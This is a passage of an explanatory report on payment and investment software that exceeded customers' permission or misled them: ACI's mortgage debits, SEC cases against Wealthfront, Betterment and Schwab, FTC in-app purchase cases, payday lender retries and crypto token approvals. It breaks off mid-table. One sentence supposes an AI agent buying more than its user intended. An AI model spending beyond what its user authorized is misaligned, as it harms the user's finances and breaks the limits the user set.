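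Borrowers had to file a claim by November 13, 2023, more than two and a half years after the incident. Anyone who did nothing would receive no payment and still lose the right to sue over the incident, according to the notice from the ACH Litigation Settlement Administrator. The $5 million fund could pay $100 to at most 50,000 people, about a tenth of those affected, and lawyers' fees and administrative costs also came out of the settlement. The settlement's advertised value of $10.55 million included the overpayments and damages payments that borrowers could keep and $1 million for changes to ACI's business practices.

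State authorities imposed another $20 million in October 2023, split equally between financial regulators and attorneys general, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' statement *State Regulators Settle with ACI Payments, Inc. for Unauthorized Transactions*. The money went to the states. Florida received nearly $745,000, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Secures $10 Million from ACI Worldwide*.

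| What ACI paid or gave up | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB penalty | $25 million | The bureau's victims relief fund |
| State settlements | $20 million | State regulators and attorneys general |
| Class settlement funds | Up to $6.5 million | Borrowers who filed claims, their lawyers and administrators |
| Excess credits | $2.86 million | About 1,200 borrowers |

In June 2023, ACI Worldwide said that third parties would probably cover most of the cost of both the CFPB order and the class action. In its securities filing, ACI named insurance as the main source of funds for the settlement and legal fees, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Mr. Cooper Pursues ACI Payments For $2.3 Billion Servicing Snafu* (2023).

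In September 2023, Mr. Cooper sued ACI to make it cover Mr. Cooper's costs too. The claims included breach of contract, negligence and misuse of confidential information. Mr. Cooper had faced ten federal class actions and two individual claims over the test, which it said it had never authorized. Its complaint acknowledged that both companies had "acted quickly" to limit the damage. By the time it sued, Mr. Cooper had stopped using ACI to process its payments.

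## Wealthfront, Betterment and Schwab: investment software that did not do what clients were told

ACI's mistaken debits appeared in borrowers' accounts overnight, and complaints began the next morning. Failures at three robo-advisers, Wealthfront, Betterment and Charles Schwab, each lasted more than three years. All three had discretionary authority to invest clients' money, and the SEC later found that each had misled clients about how its software used that authority. Wealthfront's and Betterment's software missed tax savings. Schwab's software worked as designed, but the SEC found that Schwab had designed it to hold enough cash to earn the company revenue.

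All three settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### How a purchase in one account cancels a tax benefit in another

Tax-loss harvesting means selling an investment that has fallen in value so the loss reduces the owner's tax bill. The owner usually wants to stay invested, so the software immediately buys a similar one. Wealthfront and Betterment do this mainly with exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of stocks or bonds and trade like a share.

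US investors pay tax on their gains minus their losses. Most people pay no more than 15 percent on gains from investments held for over a year, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. If their losses exceed their gains, investors can deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from other income each year and carry the rest forward.

Suppose a client owns 100 shares of fund A, bought for $100 each and now worth $80 each. The client also made a $2,000 long-term gain on another investment this year and owes $300 of tax on it. The software sells the shares for $8,000, a $2,000 loss, and puts the money into fund B, which tracks a different index but tends to move with fund A. The loss cancels the gain, so the client no longer owes the $300.

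Much of this benefit comes from delaying tax. The client's new holding cost $8,000, so if it climbs back to $10,000 and the client sells, the client will owe tax on a $2,000 gain. In the meantime, the client can keep the $300 invested. The saving is larger when the loss offsets wages or short-term gains, because the government usually taxes those at higher rates.

The wash-sale rule limits the practice. An investor who sells a security at a loss can't deduct the loss if they buy the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale. Purchases in any of the investor's accounts count, including those in an individual retirement account (IRA).

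Ten days after the sale, the same client's second account buys fund A at $80, perhaps because the client has just made a deposit. Each trade makes sense by itself, but together they change the tax result:

| Purchase in the second account | Loss the client can deduct this year | Tax saved this year | Rest of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $300 | None |
| 25 shares, taxable account | $1,500 | $225 | $500, postponed |
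| 100 shares, taxable account | $0 | $0 | $2,000, postponed |
| 100 shares, IRA | $0 | $0 | $2,000, gone for good |

In a taxable account, the client adds the disallowed loss to the cost of the new shares. The 100 shares then count as having cost $10,000 instead of the $8,000 the client paid, so the client can use the loss when selling them. The IRS's *Publication 550* allows no such adjustment for shares bought in an IRA.

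To avoid wash sales, software has to check all of a client's accounts before it trades in any of them. Form 1099-B, which brokers send after the end of the year, is only a partial safeguard because it shows a disallowed loss only if the client bought back the same security in the same account. The client can't deduct losses from other wash sales either, even though the form doesn't show them as disallowed.

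### Wealthfront's promise to monitor every account

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a white paper on its website that it "monitors all the accounts it manages for each client" to avoid trades that might trigger a wash sale. The company had not programmed its software to do so, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). At least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had a wash sale during that period.

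The wash sales came from trades that Wealthfront made for other reasons, such as rebalancing, or trading to restore a portfolio's intended mix. If a client asked for a riskier portfolio, the software might buy more of a fund it had sold at a loss the week before. A withdrawal could also trigger a wash sale if the software sold some shares of a fund at a loss within 30 days of buying more.

Wealthfront replied that wash sales were infrequent and had little effect. They made up about 2.3 percent of the tax losses it harvested from 2014 to 2016. In a statement quoted in *SEC Charges Wealthfront, Hedgeable With False Disclosures* (Thrasher and Steinberger, 2018), the company said that the average client's harvesting yield would therefore have been 5.67 percent instead of 5.8 percent. Harvesting yield is the losses harvested in a year as a share of the portfolio's value. On a $50,000 portfolio,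 the difference is about $67 of losses, or $10 of tax at a 15 percent rate, and some of that tax would only have been postponed.

That average includes the clients who had no wash sales. If they made up 69 percent of the total and everyone harvested similar amounts, the others lost the immediate use of about 7 percent of their harvest, or roughly $32 of tax a year on the same $50,000. This estimate is rough because the SEC's two figures cover different periods, and the 2.3 percent figure includes more than seven months after the false statement ended. Still, the losses would have to be very unevenly distributed for many people to have lost a large amount.

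Wealthfront's phrase "infrequent events" and the SEC's 31 percent figure can both be accurate, because Wealthfront was describing events while the SEC was counting accounts. The two error rates for Digit's overdrafts are similarly compatible.

Wealthfront could have left its software unchanged and told clients that it avoided wash sales in its harvesting trades but that rebalancing, withdrawals and changes of risk level might still cause them. The SEC found that the company had no adequate written procedure for checking that the white paper matched what it did. In its statement, Wealthfront acknowledged that it "did not have proper disclosure" on this point.

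The SEC imposed a $250,000 penalty on Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion. The penalty also covered marketing violations, including about $97,000 paid to bloggers for referrals without the required disclosures. The penalty went to the US Treasury, and the SEC did not order Wealthfront to repay clients, though the company had to send each of them a copy of the order. The SEC (2018) announced that this case and another it settled the same day were its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

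### Betterment's missed harvests

Since 2014, Betterment has offered tax-loss harvesting at no extra charge to clients who switch it on. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), clients lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits because the software scanned accounts less often than advertised, skipped some funds or did not run at all.

In January 2016, Betterment stopped scanning every account each trading day for losses to harvest. Its overall trading volume had become a constraint, so it split clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days. It did not analyse what this might cost clients or tell them about the change. If a fund dropped on Tuesday and recovered on Wednesday, clients scanned on Monday and Wednesday could miss the chance to harvest the loss.

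Betterment continued to promise daily scans in some of its marketing for more than three years. A white paper included hypothetical results based on daily scanning. On April 24, 2019, Betterment determined that its trading system could handle daily scans again and restored them.

The second problem began in September 2017, when Betterment let clients combine its own portfolios with portfolios from outside managers. Some of these used the same ETFs, so selling a fund at a loss in one portfolio could cause a wash sale if the other bought it back. Betterment programmed its software to avoid harvesting losses in some overlapping asset classes. This precaution was reasonable and would have helped Wealthfront's clients, but Betterment did not tell its own clients that mixing portfolios could reduce the losses it harvested for them.

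Betterment explained the restriction to its clients in January 2019. It did not work out who had lost money or offer to compensate them, with one exception. An outside adviser who used Betterment's platform had asked about the level of tax-loss harvesting in the accounts of the adviser's clients, and Betterment credited those clients with about $9,000.

The same adviser's question exposed a coding error. Since April 2016, two of Betterment's databases had failed to connect properly for at least 150 accounts, which left harvesting off even though the clients had turned it on. Betterment fixed the error in January 2019 and determined that it had lasted nearly three years, but its emails to clients mentioned only missed opportunities "in 2018". It paid about $28,600 in credits for that year, left out some of the clients who had lost benefits, and paid nothing for 2016 and 2017.

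Another coding error had disabled harvesting in more than 600 joint trust accounts since November 2015. Betterment learned of the error in June 2018, when a client asked a question, and fixed it soon afterwards. The company did not notify the other clients because it wrongly concluded that the error had not hurt them.

| Cause | Accounts that lost benefits | Loss | Average per account | How it came to light |
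|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on alternate days | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 | Betterment knew from the start |
| Restriction on mixed portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | $310 | Betterment knew from the start |
| Two coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 | A client and an outside adviser asked questions |

The coding errors affected few accounts but caused more than a quarter of the total loss, because clients with disabled accounts harvested no tax losses, while those on the slower schedule could still harvest most of theirs.

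Betterment (2023) replied that the problems involved less than one percent of the losses it had harvested since 2014, and that it expected the median payment to be under $100 per affected customer. Both claims are plausible, but they make the errors look smaller than they were for the worst-affected clients. The percentage compares a problem that ended in 2019 with everything Betterment harvested up to 2023. The median mostly reflects the large group with slower scans, so it is a poor guide to the effect on the joint trust accounts. Betterment also estimated that the service had saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes, which suggests that most clients were better off with it even while it underperformed.

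The SEC imposed a $9 million penalty and directed the money to a fund for the affected clients. The penalty was more than twice the estimated loss, so it should have been enough to repay clients in full with interest. Anything left over was to go to the Treasury. Clients did not have to prove a loss, because Betterment had to calculate each payment using a method that the SEC's staff approved.

Betterment also changed the terms of the service without notice. On July 23, 2018, about three weeks after the joint trust error ended, it added a disclaimer to its contract that it made "no guarantees regarding the frequency and/or timing" of harvests. The SEC did not connect the two events. The contract allowed Betterment to change the terms on its own and made clients responsible for checking its website periodically for changes. The SEC found that changing the contract this way breached the company's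 duty to its clients. Betterment revised the contract in March 2023 to require advance notice of important changes.

In July 2017 Betterment adopted a policy requiring its compliance staff to check whether software changes called for new disclosures. The false claims about daily scans remained for almost two years after that. According to the SEC, Betterment had no adequate procedure until April 2021 for making sure that the engineers who changed the algorithms talked to the people who reviewed the descriptions of them.

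### Schwab's cash allocation

Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee. Rivals charged around 0.25 to 0.30 percent of a client's portfolio each year. Schwab instead earned its revenue from the cash allocation in each portfolio, which it moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

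Digit also kept interest on its customers' savings, but its app was meant for holding savings. Schwab's clients had come to invest, and Schwab decided to keep some of their money in cash rather than put it in stocks or bonds.

Schwab told clients that it set the cash share through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and that the service would seek "optimal" returns. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the cash share "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". The SEC stated in its order that Schwab had "pre-set" the allocations "for business reasons", at a level that would earn it a minimum amount of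 revenue.

Shidler (2022) reported in *Charles Schwab & Co. will pay $187 million settlement* that some portfolios held as much as 29.4 percent in cash, though a Schwab spokeswoman said few clients had the portfolio with the most cash. Even a smaller share can cost a client more than a rival's fee. In a year when investments return 7 percent and cash pays 1 percent, a $50,000 portfolio with 10 percent in cash earns $3,200, compared with $3,500 if fully invested. The $300 difference is twice what a rival would charge at 0.30 percent, and it does not appear on any statement as a fee.

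If investments fall by 20 percent instead, the same cash saves the client $1,050. Mike Alfred, who founded a firm that tracks retirement investments, told Shidler that the case would have attracted less attention in a falling market. But the SEC accounted for risk in its finding. By Schwab's own analysis, a client who wanted a safer portfolio could usually have had one with better expected returns than Schwab's mixture.

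Others defended the practice itself. Louis Harvey, head of the research firm Dalbar, told Shidler that institutional retirement plans had for decades used cash to pay for services, which kept fees down and slightly reduced risk. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022) said that the company was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue.

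This is a reasonable defence of the business model, but a weaker one of what Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018. A free service has to earn money, and some people would choose holding cash over paying a fee if someone explained both. Institutional investors knew how the arrangement worked, as Harvey acknowledged, but Schwab's clients had read that a careful investment method determined how much cash they held. They couldn't compare Schwab's service with a rival's 0.30 percent fee without knowing that they were paying for it by holding cash.

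The software held exactly as much cash as Schwab had specified, so testing it would not have exposed any of this. Someone had to ask why Schwab had chosen that amount and compare the answer with the disclosures.

Schwab agreed to pay about $187 million, all of which went into a fund for clients. The total combined roughly $52 million in surrendered gains and interest with a $135 million penalty. By mid-January 2023, Schwab had mailed checks to everyone entitled to at least $5, without requiring a claim, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab Sends Settlement Checks to Robo-Advisor Clients* (2023). One couple received $1,873. Clients who did not deposit their checks by March 30, three months after the mailing date, forfeited the money.

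Schwab also had to hire a consultant to review its disclosures and advertising. It kept the cash allocation in its portfolios, which still averaged about 10 percent when the checks went out. David Goldstone, an analyst who follows robo-advisers, told ThinkAdvisor that better disclosure "will not remove the cash drag on portfolio performance". In a later program document, Schwab tells clients that because they pay no fee, their cash share is in most cases higher than in similar strategies.

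According to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*, Schwab still requires the cash allocation but now pays the same rate on it as one of its money market funds, 3.21 percent from June 2026. At that rate, the client in the example would give up about $190 in a year when investments return 7 percent, down from $300.

### Why clients did not notice

Customers can recognise a wrongful debit because their statement shows the date, the amount and usually a company's name, and they know whether they agreed to it. A trade that software fails to make does not appear on the statement. To notice one, a Betterment client would have needed to know which funds had fallen below their purchase price, on which days, and whether the software should have sold them. Few people who had paid for automatic investing were going to work that out themselves.

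Betterment's emails made the omission harder to notice. The company emailed clients whenever it harvested a loss, saying the service "works hard for you automatically, every day". It sent nothing when a scan found no losses or did not take place. A client with a disabled account therefore received no email, just like a client whose investments had gone up.

The outside adviser who questioned Betterment could compare harvesting across several accounts, which most clients cannot do. The client who asked about a joint trust account did find an error, but by then it had been running for more than two and a half years. The SEC did not report that any client had noticed the slower scans. Its investigation began after its staff examined the company, using a routine power that clients lack (SEC, 2023).

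Wealthfront's clients had somewhat better evidence when a wash sale took place within one account, because the disallowed loss could appear on their tax form the following year. But a client would have had to connect a figure in one box of that form with a sentence in a white paper. A wash sale between two accounts would not have appeared on the form at all.

Schwab's clients could see their cash balance whenever they logged in, but not the portfolio they would have had if Schwab had chosen the cash share only for their benefit. Schwab had done that analysis, but its clients had not. Clients would also have had little reason to complain if their accounts grew every year, even while earning less than they should have.

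Betterment could have looked for the omissions itself by listing enrolled accounts that had harvested nothing during a market fall while similar accounts had harvested several times. That list would probably have included many of the joint trust accounts. But Betterment could not have compiled it reliably for part of the period, because it had not kept accurate records of who had asked for the service. When the SEC asked which clients had harvesting switched on between March 2016 and October 2017, the company could not produce the information.

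## App stores and payday lenders: charges beyond what the payer agreed to

From 2014 to 2017, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, pursued Apple, Google and Amazon over children's purchases of virtual goods in mobile games. In each case, parents had given the company a card number, and the company charged the card for purchases the parents didn't know about. The charges appeared on card statements, but parents often found them only after the child had spent hundreds of dollars. Payday lenders, who make small short-term loans, also exceeded the permission borrowers had given them, by repeatedly debiting accounts that had run out of money.

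### How one password allowed 15 minutes of purchases

Apple required customers to link a card or another source of funds to their account before they could install any app, including a free one. Games could then sell virtual items for 99 cents to $99.99 each. Apple billed the account and kept 30 percent, according to *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014), the FTC's complaint and settlement.

When a parent typed in the account password to install a game, Apple often stored it for the next 15 minutes. If the parent handed over the phone during that time, the child could buy items by pressing "Buy", without entering the password again and with no limit on the number or the total. Buying one $99.99 item a minute for 15 minutes would cost about $1,500.

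After the 15 minutes, the phone required the password again when the child tried to buy something. A pop-up window showed the price first, but the child could dismiss it before passing the phone to a parent. The parent then saw a password request that mentioned neither a purchase nor a price. Typing the password approved the charge and allowed another 15 minutes of purchases without a password. In September 2013, Apple moved the password request ahead of the price on devices with its newest operating system, but a parent could still type the password and hand back the phone without seeing the price.

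The games made it hard for a child to tell real money from play money. In Dragon Story, which Apple rated suitable for four-year-olds, a hungry dragon led to a screen that sold "gold" for real money alongside "coins" and "food" that cost only virtual money. One customer complained of $534 in Dragon Story charges over two days. A seven-year-old spent $500 in an afternoon on another game, Tiny Zoo Friends. One mother learned from her credit card company that her daughter had spent $2,600 in Tap Pet Hotel.

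Google and Amazon began with even fewer checks. The FTC (2014) alleged that Google required no password when it introduced in-app charges in 2011. Google began asking for one in mid- to late 2012, but didn't describe the charge or say that the password would allow further purchases for 30 minutes. The parent of a five-year-old who ran up over $400 in the game Bug Village complained that "these multiple purchases were not approved by me", according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

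| | Apple | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password at launch | Required, then stored | None | None, unless parental controls were on |
| Purchases allowed after one password | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Often 15 minutes to an hour |
| Example of a child's spending | $2,600 | Over $400 | $358.42 |
| Result | Settlement, 2014 | Settlement, 2014 | Court judgment, 2016 |
| Refunds | At least $32.5 million | At least $19 million | No minimum |

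### Amazon's two and a half years of changes

Amazon introduced in-app charges in November 2011. Within a month, one of its project managers wrote that parents were "excluded from the buying process", according to the FTC. Another internal message called the situation a "near house on fire".

In March 2012, Amazon began requiring a password for single purchases over $20. According to the FTC's complaint (2014), an employee explained the cut-off by noting that "it's much easier to get upset" about a $99 purchase than a $20 one. The threshold reduced the most shocking charges but did not limit the total, so a child could still spend almost $200 without a password by making ten purchases at $19.99. In July, staff again described customers' complaints as a "house on fire".

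The FTC told Amazon in August 2012 that it was investigating. In February 2013, Amazon began asking for a password for a second purchase within five minutes of the first, but one password then often allowed purchases for the next hour, according to *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*, an account of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. The request was meant to interrupt rapid spending, but a child could keep buying for up to an hour after the password was entered.

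Amazon did not obtain informed consent on its newer devices until June 2014, shortly before the FTC voted to sue. Owners of its first-generation Kindle tablets, which no longer received software updates, could still make purchases of $1 or less without a password.

According to the FTC, Google's staff also knew that children's purchases were a leading source of refund requests, and called them "friendly fraud" and "family fraud". These terms put the blame on the family, although Google had designed the payment process. Google sent customers who wanted a refund to the game's developer first.

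### Consent to future charges

Apple settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement still allowed one approval to cover later purchases, but only if Apple told the account holder what the approval covered.

The FTC's order against Apple defines "express, informed consent" as an affirmative act by someone who could have refused, made close in time to both the purchase and a clear explanation. For a single charge, Apple must state what the charge is for, the amount, and the account it will bill. For future charges, whose amounts Apple cannot yet know, it must explain how long the permission lasts, which apps it covers, which account will be billed, and how to withdraw or change the permission. It must obtain consent to future charges at least once on each device. Apple must also design its requests so that the person answering is likely to be the account holder.

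A parent could therefore agree to 15 minutes of purchases in one game. Apple did not have to set a spending cap, so a fully informed parent could still face a large bill. The order gave parents the information they needed to refuse purchases or supervise the child, but left those decisions to them. Google agreed to similar requirements. Both companies had to let customers withdraw consent to future charges at any time.

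Commissioner Joshua Wright voted against the Apple settlement because the practice affected a "miniscule percentage" of Apple's customers, according to Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014). Apple's refund figures provided some evidence for this. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that the company had already emailed 28 million App Store customers to offer refunds and received 37,000 claims, about 0.13 percent. Most customers probably preferred typing their password less often.

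The number of claims is a poor measure of how many people Apple charged without consent, since some parents would have missed the email, forgotten the purchase or never noticed it. The FTC counted at least tens of thousands of complaints, a large number even for a company of Apple's size. Even if only a tiny share of customers were charged without consent, Apple could have protected them by adding a sentence to the password request, without taking the 15-minute period away from everyone else.

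### The judgment against Amazon

Amazon refused to settle. On April 26, 2016, Judge John Coughenour of the federal court in Seattle ruled that Amazon had broken the law. He granted the FTC summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, available when the essential facts are not in real dispute. The ruling is stronger evidence than the Apple and Google settlements because Amazon contested the case and lost.

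Coughenour applied the same three-part test of unfairness (injury, avoidability and benefits) that the CFPB later used against ACI. Under this test, the FTC did not have to show that Amazon had lied or that customers knew they had lost money.

Amazon's main defence on injury was that it gave refunds freely. Coughenour replied that this "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", in a passage the FTC quoted. Refunds help only customers who notice a charge and ask for the money back, and many had probably never learned of their purchases. He also counted the time others spent seeking refunds as an injury. Amazon's stated policy was that in-app purchases were final, which would have discouraged some parents from asking.

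Amazon also argued that a reasonable customer would have seen the risk and avoided it. Coughenour found that most customers did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and he thought it unreasonable to expect customers to look for charges in apps labelled "FREE". The app's description page included the words "In-App Purchasing", which customers could click for an explanation, but the words were smaller than the other text, in the same colour and font, and not marked as a link.

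Amazon said its system benefited customers, who preferred a "seamless" experience. The judge accepted that this might be true but saw no conflict between a seamless experience and asking for consent. A clear explanation and a single request at the start could have been more seamless than the "somewhat unpredictable password prompt formulas" Amazon had used. This answer is persuasive because Amazon's rules for password prompts depended on the price, the device and the minutes since the last purchase. It would be less persuasive if a company had to interrupt every customer to protect a few.

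The judge defined Amazon's violation as covering "all in-app charges made by account users without express, informed authorization", according to the ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*. Someone who lent a device to another person had not necessarily agreed to pay for what that person bought.

Coughenour denied the FTC's request for an injunction, a court order forbidding Amazon to repeat the conduct. He found that by June 2014 Amazon's new requests clearly informed customers about the charges and the scope of their consent. According to Davis+Gilbert's *Amazon, FTC Withdraw Appeal of Decision Holding Amazon Liable for Billing Parents* (2017), the remaining risk to owners of old Kindles called for compensation but not an injunction. Amazon therefore avoided the obligations about future conduct that Apple and Google had accepted by settling.

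### Refunds that parents had to claim

According to Carrier Management (2016), an FTC analyst put Amazon's total in-app sales at $86 million and estimated that 42 percent of the purchases were unauthorized. Amazon had already refunded $10 million, the same article reported. Forty-two percent of $86 million is about $36 million, and subtracting the refunds leaves about $26 million, close to the $26.5 million lump sum the FTC asked for. Some news reports, including Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016), instead described the whole $86 million as unauthorized.

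Coughenour called the lump sum "too high" and agreed with Amazon that the estimate might have counted failed password attempts unrelated to children's purchases. In November 2016, he ordered Amazon to notify customers and refund those who filed claims over the following year.

Amazon proposed refunding customers with gift cards unless they asked for a check. The judge rejected this because Amazon would "undoubtedly recapture some of the profits" when customers spent the cards in its store. According to Consumerist's *Amazon Must Issue Refunds, Not Gift Cards, To Parents Unfairly Billed* (2016), Amazon also wanted to exclude purchases made at certain times of day and purchases made after a customer had received a refund for a child's purchase. The second exclusion assumed that a parent who had received one refund would know how to prevent the next charge.

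The claims process removed the need to guess the total, but it required customers to identify their purchases and ask for their money. That was awkward because the judge had answered Amazon's refund defence by finding that many customers were unaware of their purchases. Amazon did have to email customers first, and its refund page had to show each of them the transactions that might qualify. This would help someone who had forgotten a charge, but not someone who ignored the email.

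Both sides appealed, and in February 2017 Coughenour put the refunds on hold. In his *Order Granting Amazon’s Motion to Stay Monetary Relief* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington), he wrote that he still disagreed with Amazon's arguments but saw "a small amount of room for debate". If Amazon paid the refunds and then won its appeal, it could not get the money back from its customers. The FTC had warned that parents' memories of which charges their children had made would fade, but he thought the list of transactions would help them remember.

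Amazon and the FTC withdrew their appeals in April. Amazon had until June 1, 2017, to start the twelve-month claims period, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* Parents whose children had bought virtual goods in the first month had been charged more than five years earlier. The FTC said that over $70 million of charges might be eligible. That figure is an upper limit on what Amazon paid, because it includes purchases that parents had approved and purchases that nobody would claim.

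Apple and Google had to pay their minimum amounts regardless of how many customers claimed refunds. If refunds were still below the minimum after twelve months, the company had to give the difference to the FTC, which could use it for other remedies or pass it to the Treasury. With a minimum, a company gains nothing by making refunds difficult, even if some of the money never reaches a parent.

### Failed debits and the fees that follow

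Payday borrowers usually repay from their next paycheck, and often give the lender permission to debit their checking account on the day it arrives. Retrying a failed debit costs the lender very little, but the borrower's bank may charge the borrower a fee each time.

In its 2016 study *Online Payday Loan Payments*, the CFPB examined 18 months of ACH debits from 2011 and 2012 by more than 330 online lenders. Half of the borrowers had at least one debit that failed or caused an overdraft, and these borrowers paid an average of $185 in bank fees, equivalent to more than five fees of $35 each. When a lender tried again after a failed debit, the retry failed 70 percent of the time.

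Retrying a failed debit could still make sense for the lender. A retry with a 30 percent chance of collecting $300 was worth $90 on average, before the lender's small costs. It cost the borrower an average of $24.50 if the bank charged $35 for each failed debit, and more if some successful debits overdrew the account. The lender did not pay those fees, so it had no reason to count them.

Suppose a borrower owes $300 on Friday and has $100 in the bank. These amounts are invented. The lender tries three times before the next paycheck arrives, and the bank returns each debit and charges $35:

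| Event | Bank fee | Balance | Still owed to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | None | $100 | $300 |
| First attempt fails | $35 | $65 | $300 |
| Second attempt fails | $35 | $30 | $300 |
| Third attempt fails | $35 | −$5 | $300 |

The borrower has lost $105 and repaid nothing. Each fee makes the next attempt slightly less likely to succeed, and a late fee from the lender would add to the debt. Nacha allows two retries, so all three attempts are within its limit.

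Of the accounts with a failed debit, 36 percent had closed by the end of the study. Some of these closures may have had other causes, since people who cannot repay a payday loan are likely to have other unpaid bills. But repeated fees can turn a small positive balance into a negative one, and banks close accounts that stay negative. The fees in the study are from more than a decade ago, and several large banks have since stopped charging for returned payments, so the same three attempts would now cost some borrowers nothing.

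Some lenders made more attempts by splitting a payment into several debits. The CFPB found that EZCORP, a Texas lender, often made three debits for one loan payment, for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the amount due. This gave the lender a better chance of collecting something, because a small balance might cover the 20 percent portion but not the whole payment. It also meant that the bank could charge the borrower three fees for one missed payment. The bureau said tens of thousands of customers had incurred fees from EZCORP's debiting practices, which included withdrawing money earlier than promised.

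In a December 2015 settlement, EZCORP agreed to refund $7.5 million to about 93,000 customers, pay a $3 million penalty, and stop collecting the remaining payday and instalment debts of roughly 130,000 people. The settlement also covered other collection practices, such as visits to borrowers' homes and workplaces, so the refunds do not measure the harm from debits alone. EZCORP had announced earlier that year that it was leaving the US payday loan business.

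### New permission after two failures

In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule requiring lenders of payday loans and some other high-cost loans to stop trying to debit a borrower's account after two consecutive failed attempts. To try again, the lender needs a new authorization from the borrower that states the date, amount and payment method of each further debit. The borrower can also ask for a single immediate payment. In the example above, the rule would have prevented the third attempt and saved the borrower $35.

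The CFPB's rule is also stricter than Nacha's in how it counts attempts. Nacha limits retries of a particular debit, so next month's payment starts a new count. Under the CFPB's rule, a lender has used both attempts if the January and February payments fail, and switching from ACH to a debit card does not restart the count.

The rule leaves a gap for overdrafts because it counts an attempt as failed only if the borrower's bank returns it for lack of funds. If the bank covers the debit and charges an overdraft fee, the lender has been paid and the count returns to zero, but the borrower may be no better off than if the debit had failed.

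Lenders objected that borrowers had agreed to the debits and could avoid further ones by revoking permission or telling the bank to stop payment. But a borrower has to do this before the next attempt, which may come within days, and the bank may charge for a stop-payment order. The industry had a stronger case for exempting debit cards, because a bank normally declines a card payment on the spot and charges nothing, so retrying a card may cause no fee. Trade groups asked the CFPB for this exemption, and it refused.

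The Community Financial Services Association of America, a payday lenders' trade group, sued over the rule in 2018. An appeals court struck it down in 2022 because it considered the CFPB's funding unconstitutional, an issue unrelated to failed debits. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024, and lenders had to comply with the rule from March 30, 2025.

Two days before that date, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcing the payment provisions and was considering narrowing the rule. The announcement did not repeal the rule, so lenders still had a legal duty to stop.

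### Another person's choices and no stopping point

The parents' permission was too broad because it let the companies bill them for what someone else chose. The borrowers owed the money and had agreed to the debit, but their permission had no end, and lenders harmed them by continuing to use it after debits had begun to fail.

The two cases need different limits. Stopping after two failed payments would not have protected parents, because their children's purchases succeeded every time. Borrowers would have entered a password if asked for one at the outset, so that step would not have prevented the retries. The app stores needed to tell account holders what entering a password allowed and to check who was using the device. Disputes are likely to start over the same issues when an AI agent buys more than its user intended.

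Software can solve the lender's problem more easily than the app store's. An app store cannot easily tell whether a parent or a child pressed "Buy", but a bank sends the lender a code when an account lacks funds. The lender's software only has to count those codes and stop trying to charge the account after the second one.

Reimbursing the consumer is harder in the lender's case. Apple and Amazon could refund a disputed purchase because they had collected the money. When a payday lender's debit fails, the lender collects nothing, and the $35 fee goes to the borrower's bank, as its fee schedule allows. To reimburse the borrower, the lender would have to cover a fee it never received.

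## LI.FI and 3Commas: stolen permissions over cryptocurrency

At two cryptocurrency services, LI.FI and 3Commas, outsiders exploited permissions that customers had given the services, whereas the app stores and payday lenders had misused such permissions themselves. In July 2024, thieves exploited a fault in LI.FI's software and took about $11.6 million from people who had let it move their tokens. In late 2022, thieves traded in the exchange accounts of 3Commas customers whose trading keys had leaked. Estimates of those losses range from $14.8 million to more than $27 million. One victim had not used 3Commas for over two years, but the key still worked.

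### Token approvals and trading keys

A token is a digital asset whose balances are recorded by a program on a blockchain. One example is USDC, a stablecoin meant to be worth a dollar. The token's program also records allowances, which set how many of a user's tokens another program may withdraw. To swap USDC for something else, a user typically approves an allowance for the swap service and then asks it to make the trade. Any unused allowance stays in place until the user cancels it.

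Approvals let a platform move users' tokens without first taking custody of them. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lending platform that has to move a lender's tokens whenever a borrower appears. Without approvals, the lender would have to hand over the tokens in advance and could lose them all if the platform failed. An approval lets the lender keep the tokens in their own wallet and withdraw permission even if the platform has stopped working.

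A standard token approval limits only the amount a program can move. Even when a user approves an exact sum, the program can send the tokens to any recipient and the permission never expires, according to *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). An unlimited approval removes the cap as well. A card issuer, by contrast, can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before money moves.

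3Commas sold bots that traded cryptocurrency automatically. Customers connected the bots by giving 3Commas trading keys to their accounts at exchanges such as Binance, which hold customers' cryptocurrency and match their orders. These keys usually allow trading but not withdrawals, which makes them look much safer than a password.

### How permission for a $100 trade can cost $5,000

The most a thief can take through a faulty program is the allowance or the wallet's balance, whichever is smaller. Suppose a user once wanted to trade $100 of USDC and has $5,000 of it in the same wallet a year later, when thieves find a fault in the trading service:

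| Approval given for the $100 trade | Allowance left a year later | Possible loss |
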